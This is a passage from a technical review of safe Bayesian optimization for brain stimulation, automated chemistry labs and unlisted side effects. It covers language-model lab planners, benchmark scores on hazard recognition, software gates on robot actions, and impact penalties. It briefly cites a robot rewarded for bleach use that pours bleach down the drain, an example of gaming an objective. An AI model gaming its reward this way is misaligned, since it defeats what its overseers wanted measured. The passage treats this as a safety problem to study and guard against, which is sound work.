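Muscle responses are easier to measure than the effects of stimulation on thinking or mood. In the rat experiments behind *Gaussian-process-based Bayesian optimization for neurostimulation interventions in rats* (Choinière, Guay-Hottin and colleagues, 2024), the strongest response was about four times the standard deviation of the noise. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge reviewed 42 studies of stimulation and drugs and found an average effect of 0.42 times the noise. For reaction times the average was 0.27, and about a third of the studies had effects below 0.2.

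Weak effects require many trials. Detecting a difference of d noise standard deviations between two settings, at twice its standard error, takes about 8/d² trials per setting, or 22 for a difference of 0.6, 200 for 0.2 and 800 for 0.1. Certifying that a setting is safe also takes many trials when the safety margin is small. If a side-effect measure is 0.2 noise standard deviations on the safe side of its limit and β is 2, certification takes about 100 readings at that setting, unless tests of neighbouring settings help. Each reading exposes the patient to a setting close to the limit.

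Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated searches over two parameters, current and pulse width, with a curved safety limit on their combination. Each search ran for eight sessions of 150 trials. They scored each search by the benefit of its recommended setting, as a percentage of the best possible benefit. All five standard acquisition functions they tried scored over 80% for effects above 0.3. The best one reached 70% for an effect of 0.2 and only 22% for an effect of 0.1.

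The searches failed because they spent too many trials at the edges of the allowed range. A setting in the middle has tested neighbours on all sides, but a setting on an edge has them on one side, and a corner has even fewer, so the model's uncertainty falls much more slowly at the edges as readings accumulate. It can end up orders of magnitude higher there than in the middle. Acquisition functions that favour uncertain settings therefore keep choosing edge settings. When effects are weak, the predicted values differ little between settings, so uncertainty mostly determines the choice. Longer length scales and more parameters make the problem worse.

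In a patient, one edge of the range is no stimulation at all, which does nothing, and the opposite edge is the safety limit, where side effects are most likely. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge corrected the searches in two ways:

1. They replaced the usual kernel with an iterated Brownian-bridge kernel, which sets the standard deviation to zero at the edges of the range. The search then has nothing to learn by testing there.
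2. They transformed the coordinates so that the curved safety limit lies on the outer edge of the range. Settings near the limit move the most, and those on the opposite edges do not move. The kernel then discourages tests at the safety limit as well.

With both changes, the best score for an effect of 0.1 rose from 22% to 70%. Early in the search, the changes raised the best score from 7% to 65%.

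The simulation suited the new kernel because the simulated benefit was zero at the safety limit and at zero current. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge that a search using the kernel could not find the best setting if it were on an edge. They also gave the search the true safety limit in advance, so the results show how to stay away from a known limit but not how to find an unknown one.

A safe search that has to find its limit must sometimes test at the edge of the safe set, because those tests enlarge the set. The new kernel would also be dangerous to use for certifying settings. A standard deviation of zero at the edge would make the model certain there without any test, so the rule would certify the edge from the predicted value alone. The kernel can help choose tests, but certification needs a model that remains uncertain about untested settings.

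### Reaction times in rats

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge later used this kernel in live rats, in *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, 2025). The rats had to choose between two ports, either by following a light or by always going to the same side, and the rule changed without warning. Earlier work had shown that stimulating the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, shortened the rats' reaction times in this task. The experimenters first confirmed that reaction times fell as soon as the current was switched on. They fell by about 59 milliseconds, nearly the same as with continuous stimulation.

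They then let the algorithm choose a current before every trial for six rats, with 775 trials per rat over five days. It found a non-zero optimum for each rat, faster than a control method that spread its tests evenly over the range. In follow-up sessions, the individual settings shortened reaction times about as much as the standard current of 300 microamperes (µA), and neither had a significant effect on accuracy. The experimenters had needed months of manual tests on many rats to find the standard current.

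Several rats reacted fastest close to the top of the range, where the Brownian-bridge kernel alone would have missed the optimum. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues had added an S-shaped prior mean to the model so that the optimum could lie at an edge.

The search optimized only reaction time, within a fixed range of currents, and did not learn any safety limit. The evenly spread tests showed that, in most of the rats, the current that gave the fastest reactions also slightly reduced accuracy and made the rats slower to start a trial. A slightly lower current often improved all three measures. *Multi-objective data-driven optimization for improving deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, by Connolly, Cole and colleagues, also objects to searches that maximize a single marker of symptom relief.

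### Harm that arrives after the test

A search can certify a harmful setting as safe if it measures safety too early. For example, suppose a person with diabetes eats the same breakfast every day and an algorithm looks for the best insulin dose. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high after the meal, while too much can push it below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which can cause confusion or loss of consciousness. The safety measure is the lowest glucose level in the hours after the injection.

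In this hypothetical case, a dose of 4 units gives a lowest level of 130 mg/dL, and every extra unit lowers it by 15. The algorithm isn't given these values and uses LoSBO's rule with a slope limit of 20 mg/dL per unit and a noise limit of 15. The first reading leaves a margin of 130 − 15 − 70 = 45, which certifies an increase of up to 45/20 = 2.25 units. The pen delivers half units, so the next dose can be 6 units. The lowest level is then 100, which certifies a dose of 6.5 units, where the search stops. The highest safe dose is 8 units, so the search ends a little low, but the level never falls below 70 mg/dL.

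Now suppose the person measures glucose too early, when it is still 40 mg/dL above its eventual low. The first reading is 170, so the algorithm certifies 8 units as safe. The early reading at that dose is 110, so it certifies 9. The true lowest level at 9 units is 55, well below the limit. The slope and noise limits were both correct for the early readings, but those readings did not measure the lowest glucose level, which is what causes harm.

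Brain stimulation has the same problem on several time scales. Ten seconds of stimulation is long enough for a patient to notice tingling, but not a change in mood. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023), in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*, write that clinicians treating psychiatric disorders often wait weeks between changes and rely on patients' own noisy reports. At two weeks per setting, the 17.7 tests that patients with tremor needed on average would take about eight months. Nagrale and colleagues therefore propose an objective measure of how stimulation affects the relevant brain circuit, which could shorten each test to seconds or minutes. This would speed up the search for effective settings, but it would not detect harm that takes weeks to develop.

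Effects can also carry over from one test to the next. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues saw no sign of this in rats, but report that it has been found in comparable experiments in people. Carry-over can cause a safe search to attribute a side effect to the wrong setting. If one setting causes dizziness that begins only after the next test has started, the harmful setting stays certified as safe and the harmless one may lose its certification. Longer pauses between tests reduce this risk but lengthen a session that is already tiring for the patient.

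### Patients who change, and ratings that miss harm

A patient's response can also change during and between sessions. Choinière and colleagues recommend choosing outcomes that stay stable for minutes to hours, so that a search can finish, and repeating sessions to follow slower changes such as recovery after a stroke. In two of Sarikhani and colleagues' patients, tremor varied considerably during the session regardless of the stimulation. Tremor often increases when a person is nervous or talking, and a smartwatch, unlike a clinician, can't take this into account.

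Changes in tolerance are more dangerous than changes in benefit. The tremor patients had not taken their medication, so the algorithm learned their side-effect limits in that state. Parkinson's medication can cause involuntary movements, so a voltage that a patient tolerated without it might be too high a few hours after a dose. The algorithm could treat the time since the last dose as a context, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with the quadrotor's speed, but this would require tests at different times of day.

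Patients' ratings are the most direct safety signal for many side effects, but they are coarse. A rating on a scale from 0 to 3 may stay at 0 up to a certain voltage and then jump to 2, which gives the Gaussian process no gradual warning. The limit on voltage increases offers some protection, but it may be too loose for sensitive patients. At a typical resistance of about 1,000 ohms, 1 V produces about 1 mA, so the woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study whose speech became slurred at 1.1 mA could have gone from 1 mA to 2 mA in a single step under that limit alone.

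Some patients also find it hard to put a number on a side effect, as Sarikhani and colleagues note. Others may not recognize the harm, because a person becoming manic can feel better than ever. Sensors could replace some ratings. Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle contractions, and computer models can estimate how far the current spreads beyond its target. Neither can detect a change of mood, so a family member's observations may be more useful for that.

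### The clinician's hand on the limits

In most of these studies, a person or a fixed range still limited what the algorithm could try. For many conditions, the approved range of stimulation settings is already limited, according to *Bayesian optimization to select electrical stimulation parameters for neuromodulation*. Such a range protects patients from extreme settings, but it is the same for everyone, even though patients develop side effects at different settings.

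A clinician can set individual limits, as the neurologist did in the first phase of the tremor study. The constraint is then known, so ordinary Bayesian optimization is enough. But the clinician usually finds the limits by crossing them, as the surgical team in Nguyen and colleagues' study did. Setting limits this way also takes an expert's time, which automation was supposed to save.

The two approaches can work together. A clinician could set a cautious ceiling from experience, without testing up to it, and the algorithm could use the patient's responses to certify settings below it. The ceiling would then limit the harm from an error in the model, and a ceiling set too high would matter less because the algorithm would still have to approach it gradually.

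Sarikhani and colleagues kept several safeguards of this kind even when the algorithm learned the limits. The 5 V ceiling was fixed, the software checked each new setting before sending it to the implant, and staff could quickly switch off the stimulation. The researchers hope the system will eventually let patients who live far from a clinic adjust their implants remotely. Those patients would gain the most from automation, but they would have nobody beside them trained to recognize a side effect or stop the stimulation.

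## Autonomous chemistry and materials laboratories

An automated laboratory, often called a self-driving laboratory, may have nobody in the room when an experiment goes wrong. An algorithm proposes a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments analyse the product. The result updates the model that proposes the next recipe. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a drug-discovery system called Eve established this loop, and later laboratories have used it to search for catalysts, materials and proteins.

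### Rules, failed runs and hazards

Chemists can specify some limits before the first run, such as the capacity of a container or the boiling point of a solvent. They discover other limits only when an experiment fails, perhaps because the reaction produces too little material to measure. A hazard is a failure that also does damage, such as a mixture that heats up out of control or a product that explodes.

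| Limit | When the search learns about it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Known constraint | Before the first run | None, because the software rejects the recipe |
| Unknown feasibility | After a failed run | A wasted run |
| Hazard | Possibly only when the harm occurs | Injury, fire or lost equipment |

Laboratories can write rules against known hazards, such as a ban on mixing two reagents. Hazards that nobody has encountered before are harder to handle. The best-known optimizers for these laboratories deal with written rules and wasted runs, so they don't address such hazards.

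Safety constraints in this field do not always concern physical hazards. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt and a version of their own SAFE-BOCP on a flow-reactor problem where a recipe counted as unsafe if its selectivity was lower than its yield, which is a matter of product quality. The search could pick any temperature from 140 to 200 °C, and no constraint covered overheating.

### Written rules in Gryffin

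Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, extended an optimizer called Gryffin to follow rules known in advance. The user supplies a short piece of code that checks whether a recipe is allowed. The limit on one variable can depend on another. For example, the temperature can go up to 100 °C in water but only 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran. An optimizer with one temperature range for all solvents would either propose heating tetrahydrofuran past its boiling point or miss the hotter recipes in water.

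Gryffin applies the rules while it looks for the recipe with the best acquisition score. It draws random recipes, discards those that break a rule and improves the rest in small steps, stopping before any step that would break one. Drawing enough valid recipes is slow when the rules allow few of them. If they allow 1%, collecting 1,000 valid recipes takes about 100,000 draws.

The main example is a reaction that attaches side groups to fullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms used in organic solar cells. Molecules with one or two side groups are useful, but those with three make the solar cell less efficient. The optimizer chose the temperature, from 100 to 150 °C, and the flow rates of the two ingredients, each up to 200 microlitres per minute. The total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microlitres per minute, and neither ingredient could flow more than twice as fast as the other. These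 rules leave about 40% of the possible pairs of flow rates. The first goal was a combined yield of at least 90% for the two useful products, and the second was a low ingredient cost.

Hickman and colleagues compared Gryffin with other optimizers on a neural network trained on data from an earlier study of a real flow reactor. Every version of Gryffin obeyed the flow constraints, and Gryffin found cheap recipes sooner than random search, a genetic algorithm or a standard Bayesian optimizer. A simulated reactor can show that the software respects its constraints and saves money, but it can't reproduce overheating unless the original data contain it.

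In a second example, Hickman and colleagues searched 1,408 candidate molecules for flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. A separate program scored how easily a chemist could make each molecule, and a minimum score of 0.9 left 959 candidates. Within 100 tests, Gryffin found better molecules than random search and the genetic algorithm did. All the properties came from calculations, and none of the constraints concerned fire or toxicity.

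### Learning which experiments fail

Scores like the one for the battery molecules are only rough guides to what a chemist can really make. Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025), in *Anubis*, compared ways to learn unknown feasibility during the search itself. They used one Gaussian process to model the results of successful experiments and another to learn from the record of successes and failures. The second process is a classifier that gives P(feasible | x), the probability that recipe x will produce a measurement. The simplest method scores recipes as in constrained Bayesian optimization, with the probability taken from the classifier:

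score(x) = α(x) × P(feasible | x)

Here α(x) is the ordinary acquisition function. Suppose recipe A has an acquisition value of 1.0 and a 30% chance of working, while recipe B has a value of 0.5 and a 90% chance. Multiplying value by probability gives scores of 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B, so the laboratory runs B.

Another method considers only recipes whose probability of working is above a threshold t, and then picks the one with the highest α(x). A third shifts the weight between the two goals as failures accumulate:

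score(x) = (1 − cᵗ) α(x) + cᵗ P(feasible | x)

where c is the share of runs that have failed so far and the user picks the exponent t. If 40% of the runs have failed and t is 1, feasibility gets a weight of 0.4. If t is 2, the weight is 0.16.

Hickman and colleagues tested the methods on perovskites, crystals that absorb light in solar cells. An earlier computer screening had found 111 stable compositions among 1,276, and seven of those also had suitable electronic properties. An unstable composition counted as a failed experiment, and each search ended when it found one of the seven. The values in the last column below are approximate because they are products of the averages reported for each method.

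| Method | Compositions tested | Share that failed | Failures before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.6% | 89.7% | 156 |
| Ignore failures | 8.9% | 86.9% | 99 |
| Score each failure as the worst result so far | 4.2% | 80.4% | 43 |
| Multiply by the probability | 5.0% | 85.4% | 54 |
| Require a probability above 50% | 4.1% | 74.8% | 39 |
| Require a probability above 80% | 5.8% | 78.5% | 58 |

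The 50% threshold did best, but the crude method of scoring each failure as the worst result so far came close. Hickman and colleagues estimate that the 50% threshold avoided about 180 failed experiments. That estimate does not fit these figures, because the search that ignored failures had only about 99 failed experiments.

The stricter threshold caused more failures because it made the search longer. The same thing happened with a set of 270 candidate cancer drugs. The data came from real experiments, in which 71 of 96 attempted syntheses had worked, and a model predicted the results for the untried molecules. Compared with ignoring failures, the 80% threshold lowered the failure rate from 33% to 20%, but it needed about 44 tests instead of 21 and so had about nine failures instead of seven.

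When a failure only wastes a run, the total resources used by the search matter more than the failure rate. Hickman and colleagues assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". For the most inconvenient violations, including the preparation of a dangerous substance, they recommend a threshold of about 80%. That is far too low for a real hazard, because even small risks add up over a campaign, and the classifier learns that a region is dangerous only after a run has failed there.

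Staying far from failures can miss the best designs, which often lie at a limit, as they do for machines and industrial plants. In every real-world benchmark problem analysed in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, the best design was on the boundary of the infeasible region.

### Predicting a dangerous reaction

A hazard-aware search has to predict harm before the first accident. For runaway heat, basic physics does part of the work. If cooling fails and no heat escapes, a complete reaction warms the mixture by

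temperature rise = c × q / C

where c is the concentration of the ingredient that runs out first, q is the heat released per mole of it, and C is the heat capacity of a litre of the mixture.

A hypothetical reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole at a concentration of 2 moles per litre, in a mixture that needs 1.8 kilojoules to warm one litre by 1 °C. If the reaction starts at 60 °C and cooling fails, the temperature could rise by 111 °C to 171 °C. If the product begins to decompose at 150 °C, this could set off a second reaction that may be more violent than the first. Keeping the mixture from exceeding 150 °C limits the rise to 90 °C and the concentration to 1.62 moles per litre.

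The limit is lower if the heat of reaction is also predicted. With a standard deviation of 15 kilojoules per mole and β = 2, the upper end of the confidence band is 130 kilojoules per mole, and the rule certifies concentrations only up to 1.25 moles per litre. An optimizer could treat this as one more written rule, but the rule now depends on predictions of both the heat of reaction and the decomposition temperature.

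A calorimeter can measure both on a few milligrams of material, so a careful laboratory tests a tiny amount first. A successful small test does not prove that a larger batch is safe, because larger vessels lose heat more slowly per litre. If a vessel becomes ten times larger in every dimension, its volume grows a thousandfold but its surface only a hundredfold, so each litre loses heat a tenth as fast. Flow reactors avoid much of this problem because they process little material at a time. At the highest flow rate allowed in the fullerene example, ten minutes of operation involves 3.1 millilitres of liquid.

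Toxicity is harder to handle inside the loop. A model can estimate it from a molecule's structure, but the laboratory measures yield and purity, not the product's effect on people, so its experiments never correct the toxicity model.

A relief valve or a heater that switches off at a fixed temperature works regardless of what the optimizer proposes. A control loop can also hold a constraint while the optimizer varies something else. *ECCBO* (2024) tested this on a simulated benchmark reactor, where a controller adjusted the temperature to hold one component's concentration at its limit while Bayesian optimization chose the set-point for another component. Every set-point the search picked satisfied the constraint once the reactor had settled, but the reactor briefly violated it at one point before settling. A brief violation of a purity limit wastes some product, but a brief violation of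 a temperature limit near the point of explosion could cause an explosion.

Garces and colleagues reported about 80% fewer constraint violations when they used safe Bayesian optimization to tune a process that separates isotopes, according to Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) in *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*.

### Language models as planners

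Many self-driving laboratories now use language models to plan experiments and operate the equipment. A chemist can describe a goal in ordinary words, and the model writes the protocol. This widens the range of things the laboratory might do, because a language model can propose new ingredients and steps, whereas the optimizer in the fullerene example could change only three numbers. *PRISM* (2026) reports that two earlier systems, ChemAgents and LLM-RDF, rely on people or manual checks to keep experiments safe.

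Those people may trust the model too much. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, cite a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 30% expressed at least moderate trust in suggestions from language models. To check whether this trust is justified, they tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The best model answered 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario, none scored above 70%.

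In one question, GPT-4o had to pick the pair of chemicals whose combined toxicity exceeds the sum of their separate effects. It chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both damage the liver, but their effects are only additive. The right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. Adding chemistry software to a language model, as ChemCrow does, gave inconsistent gains, and letting models look up reference documents often made them perform worse.

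The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 164 tasks that a laboratory robot might perform, using photographs from the robot's cameras. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and they named the hazards and planned a safe response in their own words. In the most dangerous tasks, the right response was to stop and alert somebody, or to refuse.

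| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Accuracy on the riskiest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 54.3 |

o3 had the best multiple-choice result of the three models and the worst results on the other two measures, so a multiple-choice test is a poor way to choose a planner. GPT-5.2 also helped to write the tasks, which may have flattered its score. Developers have released stronger models since, and the gap to human performance may have narrowed.

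Neither benchmark measures accidents in a working laboratory. Zhou and colleagues list 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024, but attribute none to an AI planner. Static electricity set off the laboratory accident they give as an example, an ethanol explosion in India in 2023.

### Checks between the plan and the robot

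Because language-model planners make mistakes, several groups have put a layer of ordinary software between the planner and the equipment. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a gate that allows an action only if the command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible. For example, the gate would block a robot arm from picking up a pH meter while it still holds a test tube. When the gate blocks an action, it returns an error message that the planner can use to revise its plan.

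*Safe-SDL* (2026) adds a check that runs continuously. Engineers define a safety margin m, such as the number of degrees left before a temperature limit, and a constant γ. The controller then allows only actions for which

rate of change of m ≥ −γ m

If the limit is 80 °C, the mixture is at 70 °C and γ is 0.2 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C per minute. If the planner commands a rise of 5 °C per minute, the controller reduces it to 2 °C per minute. At 79 °C, the controller would allow only 0.2 °C per minute. It does not change commands that are safe.

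This guarantee requires a correct model of how the mixture heats up, and equipment strong enough to stop the heating. If the model predicts a rise of 2 °C per minute but leaves out another 3 °C per minute from the reaction itself, the temperature actually rises by 5 °C per minute. The controller can respond as the measured temperature rises, but once the heater is off, only active cooling can help.

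Safe-SDL also requires every operation to pass through a simulation and a safety test before the robot carries it out. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) applies the same idea with a digital copy of the laboratory that rejects overfilled containers, collisions and reagent combinations on a list of incompatible chemicals. Scientists can then review a reconstruction of each run. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes Safe-SDL as the gate for a larger system, but its hardware and safety have not yet been systematically tested.

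An autonomous laboratory also needs its safety rules translated into code. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to do this from 203 written rules and paraphrases of them. Given the rule not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), the system produces a record of the two substances, the actions that could combine them (pouring, transferring and mixing), and the response (block the action).

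Yang and colleagues tested the checks on 100 simulated scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 harmless. The automatically translated rules caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and raised seven false alarms. Rules translated perfectly by hand caught 54. Even these rules missed the other 16 because the software lacked the necessary types of check, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. The abstract reports a drop in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, but this compares the trained translator with an untrained one, not a robot with checks against a robot without them. Yang and colleagues say that simulation does not establish safety in a real laboratory.

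### A compound with no close relatives

When a planner proposes a compound that nobody has made, a list of incompatible chemicals has no entry for it. Software that treats the missing entry as permission approves the compound without checking its hazards, while software that treats it as a ban prevents the laboratory from making anything new.

A statistical model might help, because it can estimate a compound's danger from data on similar compounds. Suppose the compounds in a hazard database begin to decompose at 250 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 60 °C. A Gaussian process learns from these measurements, each with an error of about 10 °C. The recipe requires heating to 120 °C, so this is the threshold, and β is 2.

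| Compound | Nearest measured relative | Predicted decomposition | Standard deviation | Lower end of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close variant | 0.3 length scales away, decomposes at 240 °C | 241 °C | 20 °C | 201 °C |
| Novel compound | 3 length scales away, decomposes at 240 °C | 250 °C | 60 °C | 130 °C |

The rule certifies the close variant because of a measurement on its relative. It certifies the novel compound only because the average compound in the database is stable. Any other compound this far from the data, including an explosive, would get the same figures. If the recipe needed 150 °C, the rule would reject all such compounds, including harmless ones.

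A laboratory searching for new battery materials selects compounds for their ability to store energy, and these may be less stable than the typical database entry, so the average may not apply to them. Checking the model against held-out compounds from the same database would not reveal this, just as a neural network's good calibration on familiar settings is weak evidence that it is well calibrated elsewhere.

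If a calorimeter shows that the compound itself begins to decompose at 170 °C, the lower end of the band becomes 152 °C, and heating to 120 °C is well supported. But the robot first has to make a sample to measure, and no certificate covers that step. Limiting the amount is the best protection. If the compound releases 2 kilojoules per gram when it decomposes, ten milligrams release 20 joules, enough to warm a teaspoon of water by about 1 °C, while a ten-gram batch releases a thousand times as much. Ten milligrams of a very toxic product can still harm someone, so the robot also needs a closed, ventilated enclosure.

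## Harms that nobody told the optimizer to measure

SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the constraints on the user's list. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gᵢ(xₜ) ≥ hᵢ for every listed constraint i and every evaluation t

Suppose a search for the best dose of a drug limits only blood pressure, but the drug also damages the liver. Liver damage appears nowhere in the algorithm or its proof, so the safety guarantee would hold even if every dose certified as safe severely damaged the liver. The blood pressure limit protects the liver only to the extent that liver damage happens to get worse as blood pressure approaches the limit.

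*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem negative side effects. In its example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every disruption. The paper treats safe exploration as a separate problem, in which the objective is right but the system doesn't know enough about the world. Safe Bayesian optimization addresses safe exploration and takes the list of constraints as given.

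### Three searches with a constraint missing

A search for a brain stimulation setting might maximize tremor relief while limiting pain. Because mood changes slowly, the patient can become depressed even if the certificate for pain is correct at every setting.

A chemical search might limit temperature but not a toxic by-product. Suppose the by-product forms when two molecules of one ingredient react, so its rate grows with the square of that ingredient's concentration. All of the laboratory's earlier runs used a concentration of 1 mole per litre, and the hottest runs made the most by-product, so limiting temperature seemed to limit the by-product too. The optimizer then raises the concentration to 3 moles per litre and keeps the mixture cool. If the wanted product forms in proportion to the concentration, it forms three times as fast as it would at 1 mole per litre and the same temperature,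 and the by-product forms nine times as fast.

A third search might tune a motor controller and limit overshoot, the distance by which the motor passes its target. More damping reduces overshoot, but it can also turn sensor noise into rapid small commands that wear out the gears. The limit on overshoot therefore pushes the search towards gear wear, which no constraint covers. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that every experiment on a robot causes some wear.

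### Why optimization makes the gap worse

In the chemical example, temperature predicted the by-product only because nobody had varied the concentration. An optimizer looks for settings that score unusually well within the listed limits, and such patterns often break down at those settings. This is a form of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimizes it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose success normally rises with its bleach use. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

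*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that reward. An agent with limited capabilities can use the same reward to improve on the status quo. A program that adjusts four controller gains in small certified steps is a very limited agent, which is somewhat reassuring. The risk grows when the search covers more parameters or when a language model can add new ingredients.

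### The arithmetic of unlisted harms

Suppose each new setting has an independent 1% chance of causing an unlisted harm. The chance that 40 new settings cause at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Making δ smaller does not change this figure, because δ bounds only the probability of violating the listed constraints.

| Chance of harm per new setting | 10 new settings | 40 new settings | 100 new settings |
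|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

Nobody knows in advance how likely each setting is to cause a harm that the optimizer doesn't measure, and a run of harmless settings is weak evidence that the chance is low. After 40 harmless settings, a chance of up to about 7% per setting is still plausible at 95% confidence, even if someone would have noticed every harm.

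Neighbouring settings are rarely independent. In the extreme case, there is only a 1% chance of any harm, but if harm occurs, all 40 settings are harmful. The expected number of harmful settings is 0.4, the same as if they were independent.

### The price of a longer list

Each constraint added to cover an unmeasured harm needs a sensor, a threshold, a noise limit and a kernel, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the constraint's safety certificate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls the explicit listing of all safety constraints "labor-intensive and brittle".

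A longer list of constraints also leaves each one a smaller share of the allowed failure probability. If the whole run may fail with probability 1%, and each constraint has its own confidence band, ten constraints get 0.1% each. In the worked example with the sound formula for β, this raises β from 5.7 to 6.3, so a reading of 2 certifies settings out to ±0.29 instead of ±0.32. With 100 constraints the range is ±0.27. Berkenkamp and colleagues use one band formula for all the functions, so they don't divide the failure probability. But their β includes the information from the readings of every function, so the band still widens as constraints are added.

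This effect is small because β depends only on the logarithm of the failure probability. The requirement that a setting be certified under every constraint has a larger effect. If 90% of the settings were certified under each constraint, and the gaps fell at random, about 35% would be certified under all of ten constraints and about 12% under all of twenty. One tight constraint can be enough to stop the search, even if the others have wide margins, and a longer list is more likely to include one.

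### Constraints that nobody can observe

Some harms are easy to name but impossible to measure. A doctor may require that a new drug does no worse than the standard one, but a patient who takes the new drug never shows what the standard drug would have done. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) handle such constraints in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*. They write the constraint as

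q(x) = Y(x) − U + ω ≥ 0

Here Y(x) is the observed outcome of the new treatment, ω is the tolerated shortfall, and U is an upper limit on what the standard treatment would have achieved. The method finds U by conformal prediction, training a predictor on part of the old data and adding a margin based on the predictor's errors on the rest. U is too low with probability at most ε.

Suppose the new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 points. The predictor estimates 9 points for the standard drug, and the margin is 5, so U is 14. With ω = 3, q is 1 and the treatment passes. With ω = 1, q is −1, and the method records a violation even though the new drug probably did better.

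The method then runs the online conformal search of Zhang and colleagues, which limits the rate of violations, with a stricter target to allow for errors in U:

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

If α is 5% and ε is 1%, the search may break the constraint in about 4% of evaluations. When a constraint contains several estimates, their errors add up. Four estimates at 1% each leave a target violation rate of about 1%. A fifth would reduce the target to zero, which is a rate the online method cannot guarantee.

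Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, with α at 10%. Recorded violations stayed below 10%, and only a few of them were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded that limit. When the tolerance was small, the search often fell back on the standard treatment. The guarantee also fails if the old data come from a different population and the correction for the difference is wrong. Avery and colleagues add that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

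The method reportedly extends easily to a constraint on any estimated quantity, which might include a by-product's toxicity. Toxicity would be a harder case, because old data describe a standard treatment well but not a new compound.

### Stop signals and limits on distance

A broad stop signal does not require anyone to name the harm beforehand. A patient can stop the stimulation because of dizziness or fear, and an operator can stop a motor that sounds wrong. If such signals caught four out of five unlisted harms before they did damage, the 33% above would fall to about 8%. But a patient who is slowly becoming manic may feel no reason to stop, and an operator may not notice a toxic by-product if it has no smell.

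A summary score can cover more harms than a single measurement, but it still counts only the harms on its list. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) uses an index that adds up points for fatigue, skin changes and hair loss, so heart damage would not raise the score. The worst grade of fatigue scores 2, the same as the lowest grades of fatigue and skin changes together, so a limit on the total treats the two cases alike.

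A limit on the distance from a known default keeps the search where experience applies. If the concentration in the chemical example may rise by at most 20%, the by-product forms at most 1.44 times as fast, rather than nine times as fast. The limit also excludes any better recipe further away, and it doesn't prevent harm that rises abruptly just beyond the default.

Choosing the default also takes care because, as Amodei and colleagues point out, doing nothing is not always passive, for instance when a robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggest starting from a policy known to be safe but not optimal. For a patient with an implant, this could be the clinician's current setting, since switching the device off would bring the tremor back.

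### Penalties on impact

Other methods penalize an agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change is. The simplest version penalizes any difference from the starting state, but this would also make the agent resist natural changes and other people's actions. Later methods usually compare the result of an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Relative reachability penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of a state as the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps needed to get there and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.996, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.96. After a vase breaks, every state in which it is intact has a reachability of 0.

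Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which need not resemble the real one. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could still pursue goal i after action a, and Qᵢ(∅) how well it could after doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

reward − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(∅))

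Suppose one auxiliary goal is arranging flowers, worth 8 with the vase and 0 without it, and another is sweeping, worth 10 either way. With λ = 0.67, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.67 × 8/18, or about 0.30. A robot that earns 1 for the direct route, which breaks the vase, and 0.9 for a detour that disturbs nothing now takes the detour.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals.

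| Side effect to avoid | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Failed |
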